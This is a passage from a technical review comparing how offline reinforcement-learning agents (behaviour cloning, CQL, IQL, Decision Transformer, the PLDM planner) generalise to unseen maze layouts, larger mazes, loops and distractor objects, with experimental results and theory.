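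In Bieszczad's tuning, Decision Transformer did best with a target return of 0, which asks the agent to fail. Every expert recording reaches the goal and earns 1, so the agent never saw a target of 0 in that dataset. As on Procgen, a nonsensical target worked at least as well as a sensible one. Decision Transformer was probably doing behavior cloning with a memory, so its lead, if real, would come from the memory.

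Neither thesis can settle which offline agents cope best with unseen layouts. Lipinskas had too few layouts for a separate validation set and tuned both agents on the training tasks. Bieszczad found that the random seed affected the result at least as much as the settings did.

### Is pessimism to blame?

Mediratta and colleagues suspect that value-based agents do badly on new levels because they are pessimistic about actions that the training data doesn't support. Almost every state in a new level is unfamiliar, so avoiding those actions may leave the agents with a poor one. A cloned policy doesn't have this pessimism and repeats whatever worked in the most similar training state.

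They didn't test this explanation by varying only the pessimism, and some of their own scores are evidence against it. CQL was already 17 points behind cloning on the Maze levels it had trained on, where the states were familiar. With mixed data, the generalisation gap averaged over all the games was similar for all six agents. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that value-based agents struggle to learn 200 levels at once.

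Weltevrede and colleagues argue that the amount of pessimism matters less than whether it respects the symmetries of the task. A symmetry is a change that leaves the best action the same. For example, rotating a MiniGrid room by 90 degrees with the agent inside it changes the picture but not the best action, because "turn left" is relative to the agent.

Suppose the true values at a junction are 0.73 for "turn left" and 0.28 for "turn right", both in a room and in a rotated copy of it. Lowering all four values by 10 is extremely pessimistic, but the left turn still leads by 0.45 in both rooms. Lowering only the left turn's value in the rotated room by 0.4 is much less pessimistic. The left turn still leads there by 0.05, so the agent acts correctly in both training rooms. But the network has to learn a difference between the rooms that doesn't exist, and it may extend that difference to rooms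 at other angles.

Weltevrede and colleagues prove two theorems about this. Both concern a very wide neural network that learns a given set of pessimistic values, where those values lead to the best actions in training:

1. If the values are the same for all training states that differ only by a symmetry, and the best action leads the wrong ones by a large enough margin, the network will very probably act optimally in the test environments too. The margin it needs doesn't depend on how pessimistic the values are.
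2. In some problems, a mildly pessimistic set of values that breaks the symmetry is certain to give poor results in the test environments, while a far more pessimistic set that respects it gives optimal ones.

They checked the theorems on a simulated arm with two joints, whose hand has to reach the centre of a circle. In training, the shoulder sat at one of four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart. In the test it could be anywhere on the circle. The table gives the average return over 50 runs, where 1 is the maximum. The amount of pessimism is the largest difference between a true value and the value that the network had to learn:

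| Amount of pessimism | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, training | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric, test | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric, training | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetric, test | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

More pessimism helped when it was symmetric and hurt when it was asymmetric. Symmetric pessimism probably helped by widening the best action's lead over the others. The last column exaggerates the effect on generalisation because the asymmetric agent had also failed in training, so the middle two columns are a fairer comparison.

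An offline agent learns its values from recorded data, so CQL's pessimism about an action depends on where the recordings include it. Recordings rarely cover different kinds of room equally. If they contain detours when the goal is on the left but only direct routes when it is on the right, CQL will lower the value of turning back much more when the goal is on the right.

One remedy is to show the agent rotated copies of its training data. Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL on recordings from a single shoulder position and tested it at positions all around the circle. Without rotated copies, it scored 0.49 with expert data and 0.32 with poor data. Adding rotated copies to the training data raised these scores to 0.94 and 0.61. They got better scores, 0.98 and 0.85, by training on the original data and penalising the policy whenever its output for a state differed from its output for the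 rotated copy. Tests with CQL gave similar results.

These findings weaken the case against pessimism itself, but they don't show what went wrong on Procgen. The theorems cover only test environments from the same distribution as the training environments, and the remedy requires someone to know the symmetries in advance. That is easy in a grid world, where a designer could rotate and mirror every room to get up to eight versions of each, as long as the mirrored versions also swap left and right turns. But the theory helps little with out-of-distribution layouts, because rotating or mirroring a single room can't produce a nine-room maze.

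A different kind of experiment also favours pessimism. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2025) studied transformers that adapt to a new task by reading a record of their own earlier attempts at it, without changing their weights. In one task, the agent sees only its own position on an open grid and has to find an invisible goal. The usual method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a transformer to imitate recordings of another agent gradually learning a task. Tarasov and colleagues kept the transformer but trained it to estimate values instead.

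On goals that were not in the training data, ordinary Q-learning beat Algorithm Distillation by 16.6 percent on average, IQL with CQL's penalty added beat it by 23.7 percent, and CQL beat it by 28.8 percent. The three value-learning methods did about equally well on the training goals, so pessimism helped only on new ones. In XLand-MiniGrid, a harder family of grid worlds, value learning scored twice as high as Algorithm Distillation. The two main grid tasks had new goals but no new walls, and the agent could make up to 100 attempts at each. They therefore measured how quickly an agent adapts, whereas a zero-shot navigation test counts only the first attempt.

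### More layouts or more recordings?

On Procgen, agents trained on more varied layouts did clearly better on new ones. Mediratta and colleagues kept the dataset at one million steps but spread it over 200, 400, 800, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 levels. As the number of levels grew, scores on the training levels hardly changed, while scores on new levels rose for all six agents. Recording ten million steps on the same 200 levels raised scores on both training and new levels only slightly and left the gap between them about the same.

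A million steps spread over 200 levels is 5,000 steps per level. Spread over 100,000 levels, it is 10 per level, which may be less than one complete episode. The agents evidently learned more from brief experience of many levels than from repeated experience of a few.

Part of the improvement may come from a better expert, though. For each number of levels, Mediratta and colleagues trained a new PPO agent on that many levels and recorded its play. An expert trained on 100,000 levels can't rely on memorising them as much as one trained on 200, so its actions may follow rules that transfer more easily. Recording the same expert on different numbers of levels would separate the effect of a better expert from the effect of more levels in the data.

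In the four-room world, increasing the mixed data from 1,000 to 100,000 steps on the same 40 tasks raised the scores of both CQL and cloning on new walls by about 40 percent. Lipinskas points out that this contradicts the Procgen result, but the two experiments used very different amounts of data per layout. A four-room layout has 40 open tiles and four directions to face, so the agent can be in about 160 states. A thousand steps over 40 tasks is only 25 per task, too few to cover most of those states, while 100,000 steps is 2,500 per task. The extra data therefore showed the agents parts of each layout that the smaller dataset had missed. On Procgen, the smallest dataset already had 5,000 steps per level, and further recordings of the same expert probably repeated much the same routes.

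Variety within a layout therefore seems to matter as well as variety between layouts. But adding poor data doesn't always help. When Mediratta and colleagues trained six agents on up to ten million steps from the PPO agent's whole training history, including its clumsy first attempts, all six did badly even on the training levels. They scored around 0 or below, where 0 is the benchmark's minimum reference score.

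### Planning with a learned model of movement

The agents so far all learn which action to take. Sobal and colleagues tested a planner, PLDM, that instead learns what each action does and works out a route during the test. They compared it with five other agents in their random 4-by-4 mazes, where the moving point has momentum and all the data come from random actions. GCIQL and HIQL are versions of IQL that receive a goal, and GCBC is a version of behaviour cloning that also receives one. CRL learns which goals are reachable from each state. HILP learns a map of states in which distance reflects the number of steps between them.

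PLDM has two networks. An encoder, $h$, turns a picture of the maze into a grid of numbers, $z$, which also includes the agent's velocity. A predictor, $f$, takes these numbers and an action and predicts the numbers for the next moment:

$$\hat{z}_0 = h(s_0), \qquad \hat{z}_{t} = f(\hat{z}_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

Training makes each prediction match the encoding of the actual next picture. With this goal alone, the encoder could give every picture the same numbers, which would make the predictor always right but useless. Extra terms in the loss prevent this by requiring the numbers to vary between pictures and to contain enough information to recover the action.

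During the test, PLDM receives a picture of the goal, $s_g$, and looks for the actions that minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \left\lVert h(s_g) - \hat{z}_t \right\rVert,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead. It tries out many random sequences of actions in the model, favours those that bring the prediction closest to the goal, and improves the plan accordingly. In the mazes it carries out four actions and then plans again from wherever it is. It never needs a reward or a good demonstration, since a random push into a wall shows what walls do just as well as an expert's move does.

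All six agents could solve a single fixed maze they had trained on, but only PLDM did well in new mazes, even when it had trained on five layouts. The others did poorly even after training on up to 40 layouts. PLDM was also the only agent that didn't get worse as the test mazes' edit distance from the five training mazes grew.

A likely reason is that the planner has less to learn. It can predict the next moment from the agent's immediate surroundings, and a wall stops a moving point the same way in every maze. A policy has to choose a direction based on the entire layout, and a single new wall can reverse which direction is correct.

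The design of the networks may also have contributed to PLDM's advantage. Its predictor for the mazes is a small convolutional network, which applies the same calculation at every place in the picture, so anything it learns about a wall in one corner also applies in the others. The five competitors used standard implementations from other projects. Giving them a similar network would show how much of PLDM's advantage comes from planning. The main comparison was also small, with one attempt in each of 40 new mazes, though the researchers repeated it with three training runs.

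Planning with PLDM is slow. In a separate two-room world, where it replanned after every step, a 200-step episode took 13.4 seconds, about 110 times as long as the 0.12 seconds GCIQL took. This limits PLDM to roughly 15 actions per second. PLDM also came last of the six agents in that world, where the walls stayed the same, when all of them had plenty of good data.

*Imagined Autocurricula* also begins with a learned model, but uses it to train the agent rather than to search at test time, which saves computation during the test. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, predicts the next picture of a Procgen game from the last four pictures and actions. A second network predicts the reward and whether the episode is over. The agent learns by trial and error inside this imagined game, so it can try a shortcut that nobody recorded and, if the model is accurate, find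 out that a wall blocks it.

Half of the imagined episodes start from a randomly chosen recorded state and last for a random number of steps. The other half reuse earlier starting points, favoring those where the agent did better than it had predicted, because it still has something to learn there. As the agent improves, it practices in harder situations.

In seven Procgen games, agents trained this way did better on new levels than agents trained with earlier offline methods. This supports the case for learned models in environments richer than a 4-by-4 maze. But every imagined episode starts from a recorded picture, so the practice levels probably stay close to the recorded ones.

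### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in so many ways that their rankings can't be combined into one:

| Test | Recordings | Training layouts | Result on new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediratta and colleagues, Maze | Expert | 200 | Cloning 45%, Decision Transformer 39%, IQL 27% |
| Mediratta and colleagues, Maze | Mixed | 200 | Decision Transformer 55%, cloning 48%, IQL 21% |
| Lipinskas, four rooms | Expert, mixed or random start | 40 | Cloning and CQL about equal |
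| Bieszczad, four rooms | Expert | A fixed subset | Decision Transformer ahead of cloning |
| Sobal and colleagues, point mazes | Random | 5 to 40 | Only the planner did well |
| LEAP study, room to nine-room maze | Expert | Single rooms | IQL 65.5%, Decision Transformer 24.5% |

Data quality explains some of the differences. Cloning is hard to beat when the data contain mostly good actions, but in Sobal and colleagues' mazes every action was random. GCBC can still learn something from such data by treating a place the agent happened to reach as the goal, but the recorded route there is seldom a good one.

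Unseen layouts also vary in how novel they are. Forty layouts are about half of what the four-room generator can produce, but less than one percent of what the point-maze generator can. This may be why cloning and CQL coped with new walls in one environment while related methods failed in the other. This explanation also fits the finding in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that varied training tasks narrow the generalisation gap.

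The results for IQL and Decision Transformer are harder to reconcile. IQL scored far above Decision Transformer in the nine-room maze but clearly below it in Procgen's Maze, although both tests used expert data. In the LEAP study, IQL had a transformer much like LEAP's and received coordinates as well as a picture of the grid. On Procgen, it learned from pixels alone and used a different type of network from Decision Transformer's. It also trained on 200 complete mazes there, whereas in the LEAP study it trained on simple rooms, where values may be easier to estimate. Nobody has yet run both agents with the same network and inputs on both kinds of training data, so these scores may depend more on the network than on whether the agent is value-based or a sequence model.

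## Why does success fall as mazes grow?

Unfamiliar walls can't fully explain why agents do worse in large mazes, because LEAP did worse in large mazes even after training on similar ones. A larger maze has longer routes, goals farther away than any recording reaches, more places to remember and often more loops. Each of these can lower the success rate on its own. Some of the evidence for these effects comes from agents that learned online or from networks trained on solved mazes, so it applies only indirectly to offline agents.

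### Errors along a longer route

An agent has more chances to fail on a longer route. With a 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it completes 82 percent of 20-step routes and 40 percent of 90-step ones.

This calculation overstates the fall if the agent can undo its mistakes. In an open MiniGrid room, a wrong turn adds two actions, and a step in the wrong direction adds at most six. An agent that wastes six actions on 1 percent of its steps needs about 96 actions for a 90-step route, so with a generous step cap it would almost always succeed. The agent can't recover if it walks into lava, for example, or gets stuck repeating the same moves.

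A cloned agent may also get worse after its first mistake, because the mistake takes it to a state that the expert rarely or never visited, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this problem, known as compounding errors. In the extreme case, every action after the first mistake is wrong. If the chance of making that first mistake is 1 percent at each step, the agent takes an average of 2 wrong actions in 20 steps and 31 in 90 steps. An agent that recovers immediately from each mistake averages 0.2 wrong actions in 20 steps and 0.9 in 90. Making the route 4.5 times as long multiplies errors by 4.5 with recovery and by about 16 without it.

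Theory also allows larger errors on longer tasks. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), the standard error bound for behaviour cloning grows with the square of the number of steps. If bad actions can be undone, an agent that practises online and asks an expert for corrections can reduce this to linear growth.

Grid worlds probably understate the problem for robots. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that compounding errors seem milder with discrete states and actions, such as MiniGrid's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as the force on a rolling ball, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the physics is stable. Training on expert recordings that cover a wide range of states avoids this.

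Value-based agents can also accumulate errors during training. An ordinary Q-learning update moves value back one step, so the reward at the end of a 90-step route has to pass through 90 estimates. An update that looks ten steps ahead passes it through only nine. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compares these updates in offline agents. The one-step agent had larger errors in its values and struggled with long tasks under all the settings tested. The data covered the environment evenly, so actions missing from the data did not cause this. Such errors do the most harm far from the goal, where a detour hardly changes an action's value.

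A researcher can test whether accumulated errors explain the drop in success by putting the agent back on a shortest route after every wrong step and counting its errors per step. If this error rate is the same in small and large mazes, but the success rate without these corrections falls, accumulation is the likely cause. If the error rate rises with maze size, the agent is making worse choices in larger mazes.

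A second check tests for compounding errors. An expert labels the states that the agent reaches during its own attempts, and the agent trains again with these corrections. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* used a version of this method to test whether long uninterrupted action sequences help robots because they reduce compounding errors. In an offline study, the method can only diagnose the problem, since the retrained agent has learned from new interaction.

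### Goals that no recording reaches

In this example, three rooms are in a row, and the agent can step in four directions. The dataset contains three walks: from A to doorway B, from B to doorway C, and from C to D.

```
#############
#A..#...#...#
#...B...C..D#
#...#...#...#
#############
```

In the test, the agent must travel all the way from A to D. Each leg of the trip appears in a recording, but no recording contains both A and D, so the agent has to stitch the three recorded walks together.

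A cloning agent that receives a goal usually learns from pairs of a state and a later state in the same walk. If the data contains one walk from A to B, another from B to C and a third from C to D, the agent learns to go from A to B but is never trained to head for D from A. Q-learning can, in principle, pass the value of reaching D back through all three walks. With a discount factor of 0.99, that value is 0.98 at C, 0.94 at B and 0.90 at A. This works because the walks share the exact tiles B and C. A moving point hardly ever returns to exactly the same position, so its network has to treat nearby positions as almost the same place.

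Sobal and colleagues tested stitching in a world with two rooms and one door, where neither the wall nor the door ever moved. The agent had 200 steps to reach a goal in the other room. In the ordinary data, about 35 percent of trajectories passed through the door. In a second dataset of the same size, every trajectory stayed in one room. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Agent | Ordinary data | No door crossings |
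|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PLDM, the planner | 79.6 | 34.4 |
| HIQL | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| GCIQL | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| CRL | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCBC, behaviour cloning | 86.0 | 8.4 |

The agents had data from both rooms, so unfamiliar walls can't explain these falls. Even GCIQL, a value-based agent, lost almost as much as cloning. This test is harsher than the example with three walks because the data contains no steps through the door. Q-learning therefore can't pass value from one room to the other along recorded steps, and the network has to infer without an example that the door is passable.

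HILP was the exception. Sobal and colleagues suggest that its learned map of states makes it easy to join the two rooms. But HILP failed in their new mazes, so joining recordings in a familiar place is evidently a different skill from finding a way around new walls.

In another test, the researchers allowed door crossings but shortened the recordings. The hardest trips take about 90 steps, so an agent with 16-step recordings has to join at least six of them. HILP and the planner still did well, but the four agents that learn to reach a given goal failed. Sobal and colleagues think those four failed because they had trained only on nearby goals. Random movement causes the same problem even in long recordings. In a world 64 pixels wide, the two most distant points in a random trajectory were about 10 pixels apart on average, compared with 28 in the ordinary data.

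Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, treat stitching as a form of generalisation in which the agent must travel between a start and a goal it has seen separately but never as a pair. More recordings don't necessarily help. If one person only walks from A to B and another only from B to C, even a million recorded walks won't include a trip from A to C.

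They tested this offline with new data recorded in D4RL's mazes. Each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, but the trained agents had to travel between regions. Decision Transformer struggled, as did RvS, a simpler network that also imitates actions given a goal. Ten times as much data barely helped Decision Transformer, and adding layers made no difference.

Ghugare and colleagues also found that most of the test pairs in D4RL's original maze data occur together in the recordings. A high score on these mazes is therefore weak evidence of stitching, although Fu and colleagues designed them to test it.

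Their remedy changes some of the goals in the training data. For a step from the first walk, whose goal is B, the method finds a state near B in another walk and replaces the goal with a later state from that walk, such as C. The agent now has an example of how to leave A when the goal is C. With this change, both agents improved on five of six maze tasks. But one replacement joins only two walks, so it doesn't produce an example of leaving A for D. The method also needs a measure of which states are close together, and straight-line distance could match two tiles on opposite sides of a wall. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead gives supervised agents a learned estimate of how likely they are to reach the goal.

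Online experiments suggest that the divide between the two families is less sharp. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to carry boxes to a neighbouring quarter of a small grid, then tested them on carrying boxes to the opposite quarter. Q-learning was nearly perfect with one box but never succeeded with four. With more boxes, the agent more often created arrangements not seen in training, such as boxes scattered over several quarters.

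In a second test, where every arrangement along the way was familiar, some methods that learn from the results of whole episodes, without passing value from state to state, also stitched well. Larger networks narrowed the generalisation gap for both kinds of method. Extra layers didn't help Decision Transformer, but the two findings are compatible because the box-moving agents estimated values and collected 500 million steps of their own experience.

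In the three rooms above, the stitched route stays on recorded tiles. In a new, larger maze, the states along the route are unfamiliar, so even an agent that stitches well may fail.

A researcher can isolate the effect of missing pairs by testing the agent on trips of equal length in one familiar maze. In half of the trips, the start and goal occur together in some recording, and in the other half they don't. If the agent does worse on the second half, distance can't be the reason.

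### From nearby goals to distant ones

An agent would not need recordings of long trips if learning all the short ones were enough. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call this ability horizon generalisation. They connect it to planning invariance, which means that the agent takes the same action whether it receives the final goal or a waypoint on the way there:

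$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi(a \mid s, w),$$

where $w$ is the waypoint that a planner chooses between the state $s$ and the goal $g$. In the three rooms, a planning-invariant agent leaves A in the same direction for D as for B.

Their main theorem concerns agents that estimate the distance $d(s,g)$ to a goal and take the action that brings it closest. The estimates must obey the triangle inequality,

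$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g),$$

so a trip can't be longer than the same trip by way of a waypoint. If such an agent acts optimally whenever the start and goal are less than some fixed distance apart, it also acts optimally for every longer trip. The proof repeatedly doubles the distance. A trip up to twice as long as the agent has mastered has a waypoint within the mastered distance. The agent takes the same action for the goal as for that waypoint, so it masters the longer trip too, and the argument starts again from there.

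The theorem requires the agent to master every short trip in the environment, and Myers and colleagues explicitly exclude states that the agent has never seen. The theorem therefore covers long trips through a maze the agent knows in full, but not a larger maze with new walls.

Real agents lose some success each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues measure this with $\eta$, the share of its success rate that an agent keeps when the goal is twice as far away. If an agent starts at 100 percent, its success rate at eight times the distance is about 51 percent with $\eta = 0.8$ at every doubling, and 12.5 percent with $\eta = 0.5$.

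In a small navigation task, an agent first used a table of distances measured from short trajectories. After the table was adjusted to obey the triangle inequality, the agent reached distant goals almost as reliably as near ones. In the next tests, which used neural networks, CMD-1, whose design guarantees the inequality, had an $\eta$ of about 0.8. Networks that used ordinary straight-line distance between learned representations had an $\eta$ of about 0.5. Agents with more planning invariance generally had a higher $\eta$. The exception was an agent that acted at random. Waypoints made no difference to it because it ignored the goal, but it was bad at reaching even nearby goals.

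Myers and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Every method succeeded less often on the distant goals, and both the learning method and the network design affected the size of the drop. In a winding corridor and with a humanoid robot, CMD-1 also kept more of its success than a standard network did. However, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that a network of this kind lowered success in their online box-moving tests. They suspect that its ability to represent distances that differ by direction hurt there, because the way back was always as long as the way out.

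A single value of $\eta$ can be misleading because $\eta$ depends on the starting distance. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a fatal error, doubling a route from 20 to 40 steps preserves 82 percent of the success rate, but doubling it from 80 to 160 preserves only 45 percent. Researchers should therefore measure $\eta$ at several distances.

Testing the agent with waypoints can isolate this cause. The agent makes the same trips twice, once with only the final goal and once with a series of waypoints from a shortest-path planner. If the waypoints restore its success, it can travel each short leg between them but can't tell which way to go to reach a distant goal. If they don't, it is probably failing on the short legs.

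### Remembering where the agent has been

Limited memory can make success drop suddenly at a particular maze size. A MiniGrid agent with a 7-by-7 view may see two identical corridors and have to remember which one it has already tried. Suppose a Decision Transformer with a context of 20 steps explores a dead end 12 tiles long. Going in, turning round and coming back takes 26 actions, so when the agent returns to the junction, its context no longer includes the moment it went in, and it may go in again. A dead end of 5 tiles takes only 12 actions, so the moment of entry is still in the context when the agent returns.

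Even the agents that collect the data may need memory. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) trained online agents to collect data in 15-by-15 mazes, where each agent sensed its position and the distance to the nearest walls. Without an LSTM, a type of network with memory, the agents made hardly any progress in some mazes, especially those with two or three goals.

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, tested online agents in mazes much larger than the 15-by-15 grids they had trained on exclusively. Their method, ACCEL, starts with empty rooms and makes small changes to layouts where the agent still has something to learn. ACCEL's agents, which had a partial view and an LSTM, solved 53 percent of 51-by-51 mazes, compared with 25 percent for the next best method, but only 8 percent of 101-by-101 mazes.

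Parker-Holder and colleagues note that exploring such a large maze requires the agent to keep track of its position. But they report that successful agents in the 51-by-51 mazes roughly followed the left-hand rule, which means keeping the left hand on the wall while walking. This takes very little memory but many steps. Following the walls through an entire loop-free maze takes about 2,500 forward moves on the smaller grid and 10,000 on the larger.

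Accumulated errors could explain the drop as well as a memory failure could. If the agent has the same small chance of losing the wall for good at every step, a success rate of 53 percent becomes $0.53^4$, or 8 percent, over a route four times as long, which matches the measured score. The match may be a coincidence, since the scores are averages over several trained agents, but it makes the fall from 53 to 8 percent weak evidence of a memory failure.

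A more direct test gives the agent the information it would otherwise have to remember. In *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an online agent found more than 90 percent of targets in mazes larger than any in its training. The paper compares this agent with one that received its exact position and the best direction to move in, and reports a large gap between the two. This comparison combines two kinds of help, because the second agent did not have to work out a route either.

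A map that shows only the tiles the agent has already seen would better isolate the effect of memory. A researcher could train two agents on the same recordings, one with this map and one without, and test both in mazes of increasing size. The map contains only what an agent with perfect memory would remember, so if the gap between the two agents' success rates widens as the mazes grow, memory is part of the problem.

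### Loops make a maze hard in another way

The left-hand rule can fail in a maze with loops, where an agent may follow the wall around an isolated block forever. So an agent that solves larger mazes may have learned a rule that works only while the mazes stay similar in other ways.

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) reports an example of this in supervised learning. Its networks receive a picture of the whole maze, with the start and goal marked, and draw the shortest path rather than moving through the maze. Limited memory of past views therefore can't explain their failures.

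The network DT-Net (unrelated to Decision Transformer) applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can use more computation on a larger maze. It was trained on 9-by-9 mazes without loops, where the start was always a dead end. With 3,000 repetitions, it solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 by 99. But when the start no longer had to be a dead end, its accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent. Loops also sharply reduced its accuracy, and extra repetitions didn't help.

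The failures with loops resemble those of a simple method called dead-end filling. It fills in any dead end other than the start or goal, then any new dead ends that this creates, until none are left:

```
No loop      Loop
#########    #########
#S.....G#    #S.....G#
###.#####    ###.#.###
###.#####    ###...###
#########    #########
```

In the left-hand maze, dead-end filling removes the side passage and leaves the path from S to G. In the right-hand maze, the lower passage has no dead end, so it stays in the answer along with the direct path. DT-Net gave the same answer as dead-end filling in 98.8 percent of 143,000 mazes, including many that both got wrong. The match isn't complete, since dead-end filling also works when the start isn't a dead end.

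Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on mazes with loops. Turning just 1 percent of the walls into openings greatly improved DT-Net's overall accuracy. But as they added more loops to the training data, the networks got worse at solving larger mazes. More varied training data can evidently help with one kind of difficulty and hurt with another.

Going from one room to nine can add loops as well as distance. Nine rooms in a three-by-three grid share 12 walls. Eight doorways are enough to connect them all, and each extra doorway adds a loop. To isolate the effect of loops, a researcher can add openings to a maze while keeping its size, start, goal and shortest route length the same.

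## What do distractor objects and clutter change?

Adding objects to a room can make the agent's task harder even if the room stays the same size. The agent may have to walk around the objects, tell them apart from the goal or ignore them. Researchers often call all of these objects distractors, but an agent can handle one kind well and another badly.

### One room, three distractors

In this room the agent (A) has to reach a red ball (G). The dividing wall has two gaps:

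```
Original   Blocking   Look-alike   Repainted
#######    #######    #######      %%%%%%%
#..#..#    #..#..#    #R.#..#      %..%..%
#A...G#    #A.X.G#    #A...G#      %A...G%
#..#..#    #..#..#    #..#..#      %..%..%
#.....#    #.....#    #.....#      %.....%
#######    #######    #######      %%%%%%%
```

In the blocking room, a grey box (X) fills the upper gap, which tests route finding by lengthening the shortest route from 4 moves to 8. In the look-alike room, a red box (R) stands in the corner. The route is unchanged, but an agent that has learned to approach anything red may go to the box, so this room tests whether the agent can identify the goal. In the repainted room, only the wall colour changes, so an agent that fails there has a problem with perception.

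A single score for "rooms with distractors" can hide these differences. Suppose one agent succeeds in 20 percent of blocking rooms and 95 percent of both look-alike and repainted rooms. A second agent succeeds in 90 percent of blocking rooms, 25 percent of look-alike rooms and 95 percent of repainted rooms. Both average 70 percent across the three kinds, but the first needs better route finding and the second needs to learn what the goal looks like.

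An object can also block the agent's way and resemble the goal at the same time, as a red box in the upper gap would. The 14 obstacles in LEAP's easy-to-hard test may have done both. In some tasks, such as GenPlan's level with blocked paths, the agent may also have to move the object.

### Objects in the way

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, used an automated research system to compare ways of steering a simulated four-legged robot through a 30-metre square room full of cylindrical obstacles. The robot senses obstacles with 64 laser beams and always knows the distance and direction to the goal, so it can't mistake an obstacle for the goal, and colours don't matter. This makes the experiment a fairly pure test of how well the robot copes with obstacles that block its path.

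Every agent trained with 0.04 obstacles per square metre, or about 36 in the room. The tests used six densities from 0.01 to 0.16 (about 9 to 144 obstacles), with 100 episodes at each. An episode failed if the robot hit something, fell over or took longer than 60 seconds.

Success fell by tens of percentage points at the highest density. Changing the obstacles' shape or size lowered it by at most 4 to 9 points, and room size also had a single-digit effect.

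Some geometry helps to explain why density matters so much. The robot and the obstacles each have a radius of 0.3 metres, so an obstacle blocks a straight path if its centre lies within 0.6 metres of it on either side. If the obstacles are scattered at random with density $\delta$, a straight path of $L$ metres is clear with a probability of about

$$e^{-1.2\,\delta L}.$$

For a 20-metre path, that is 79 percent at the lowest density, 38 percent at the training density and 2 percent at the highest. A robot that mostly walks straight at the goal can do fairly well in training but has to weave between obstacles in the hardest test. For size alone to block straight paths as often as the highest density does, the obstacles would need a radius of 2.1 metres, seven times the original. The number of points lost when a property changes therefore depends on how much it changes, and the small effect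 of obstacle size doesn't show that size is harmless in general.

Zhang and colleagues combine the six success rates into one score that gives more weight to crowded rooms:

$$S = \frac{S_{0.01} + S_{0.02} + S_{0.04} + 1.5\,S_{0.08} + 2\,S_{0.12} + 2.5\,S_{0.16}}{9}.$$

These are the starting scores for each method:

| Method | Learns from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, with a planned route as extra help in training | Its own practice | 85.8 |
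| PPO | Its own practice | 83.0 |
| Behaviour cloning, predicts velocities | Expert recordings | 78.7 |
| Behaviour cloning, predicts waypoints | Expert recordings | 63.4 |
| IQL | Expert recordings | 63.0 |

Densities above the training density carry two thirds of the score's weight. If an agent succeeded in 95 percent of episodes at the three lower densities, a score of 63 would mean a weighted average of only 47 percent at the three higher ones. IQL and the waypoint agent lost the most performance in the two most crowded settings.

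IQL's low score is hard to explain. It learned from the same 8.65 million expert steps as the cloned agents and chooses actions by weighted imitation, so one might expect it to do about as well as cloning. Changing its network, its reward scale or the strength of its weighting moved its score by less than 3 points. The recordings contain only successful trips, so IQL had no data on the consequences of a collision, but neither did the cloned agent. Each score in the table except IQL's comes from a single training run. A later version of the velocity-cloning agent averaged 81.3 over three runs, so its lead over IQL is probably real.

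For offline learning, the most useful result came from changing the expert. The original expert turned but never stepped sideways in its recordings. Turning was enough to get through the training room, but an agent sometimes needs to sidestep in a crowded room, and that action is out-of-distribution for one that learned from this expert. The research system gave the expert the ability to sidestep and brake, then retrained the cloned agent on new demonstrations recorded at the same training density, so the agent saw no more clutter than before. The retrained agent handled clutter better, and its score rose from 78.7 to 91.0, the highest of any trained agent in the study.

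The waypoint agent performed very badly after training on similar recordings, scoring 8.1 in a single run. A separate controller that can't move sideways turns its waypoints into movements, so demonstrations of sidestepping and braking taught the robot to stop. A blocked agent may therefore plan a route around an obstacle that its controller can't follow.

### Objects that resemble the goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal and still get a perfect score in training. In an earlier experiment with Procgen's Maze, an online agent learned to reach a yellow gem and then faced mazes that contained a yellow star and a red gem. Except when it got stuck in a corner, it almost always went to the star, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

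Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of choice on a larger scale. They trained 298 online agents with PPO in random 8-by-8 mazes, where each goal was one of 12 combinations of colour and shape. Some agents trained with only the goal in the maze, and others with a distractor as well. The researchers then tested the agents in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects and running 100 episodes per pair. They recorded whether the agent reached the first object, the second or neither within 200 steps.

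The agents' preferences among objects were largely consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. These scores predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. An agent that goes to the wrong object may therefore be pursuing a consistent goal of its own, and more practice at finding routes wouldn't fix that.

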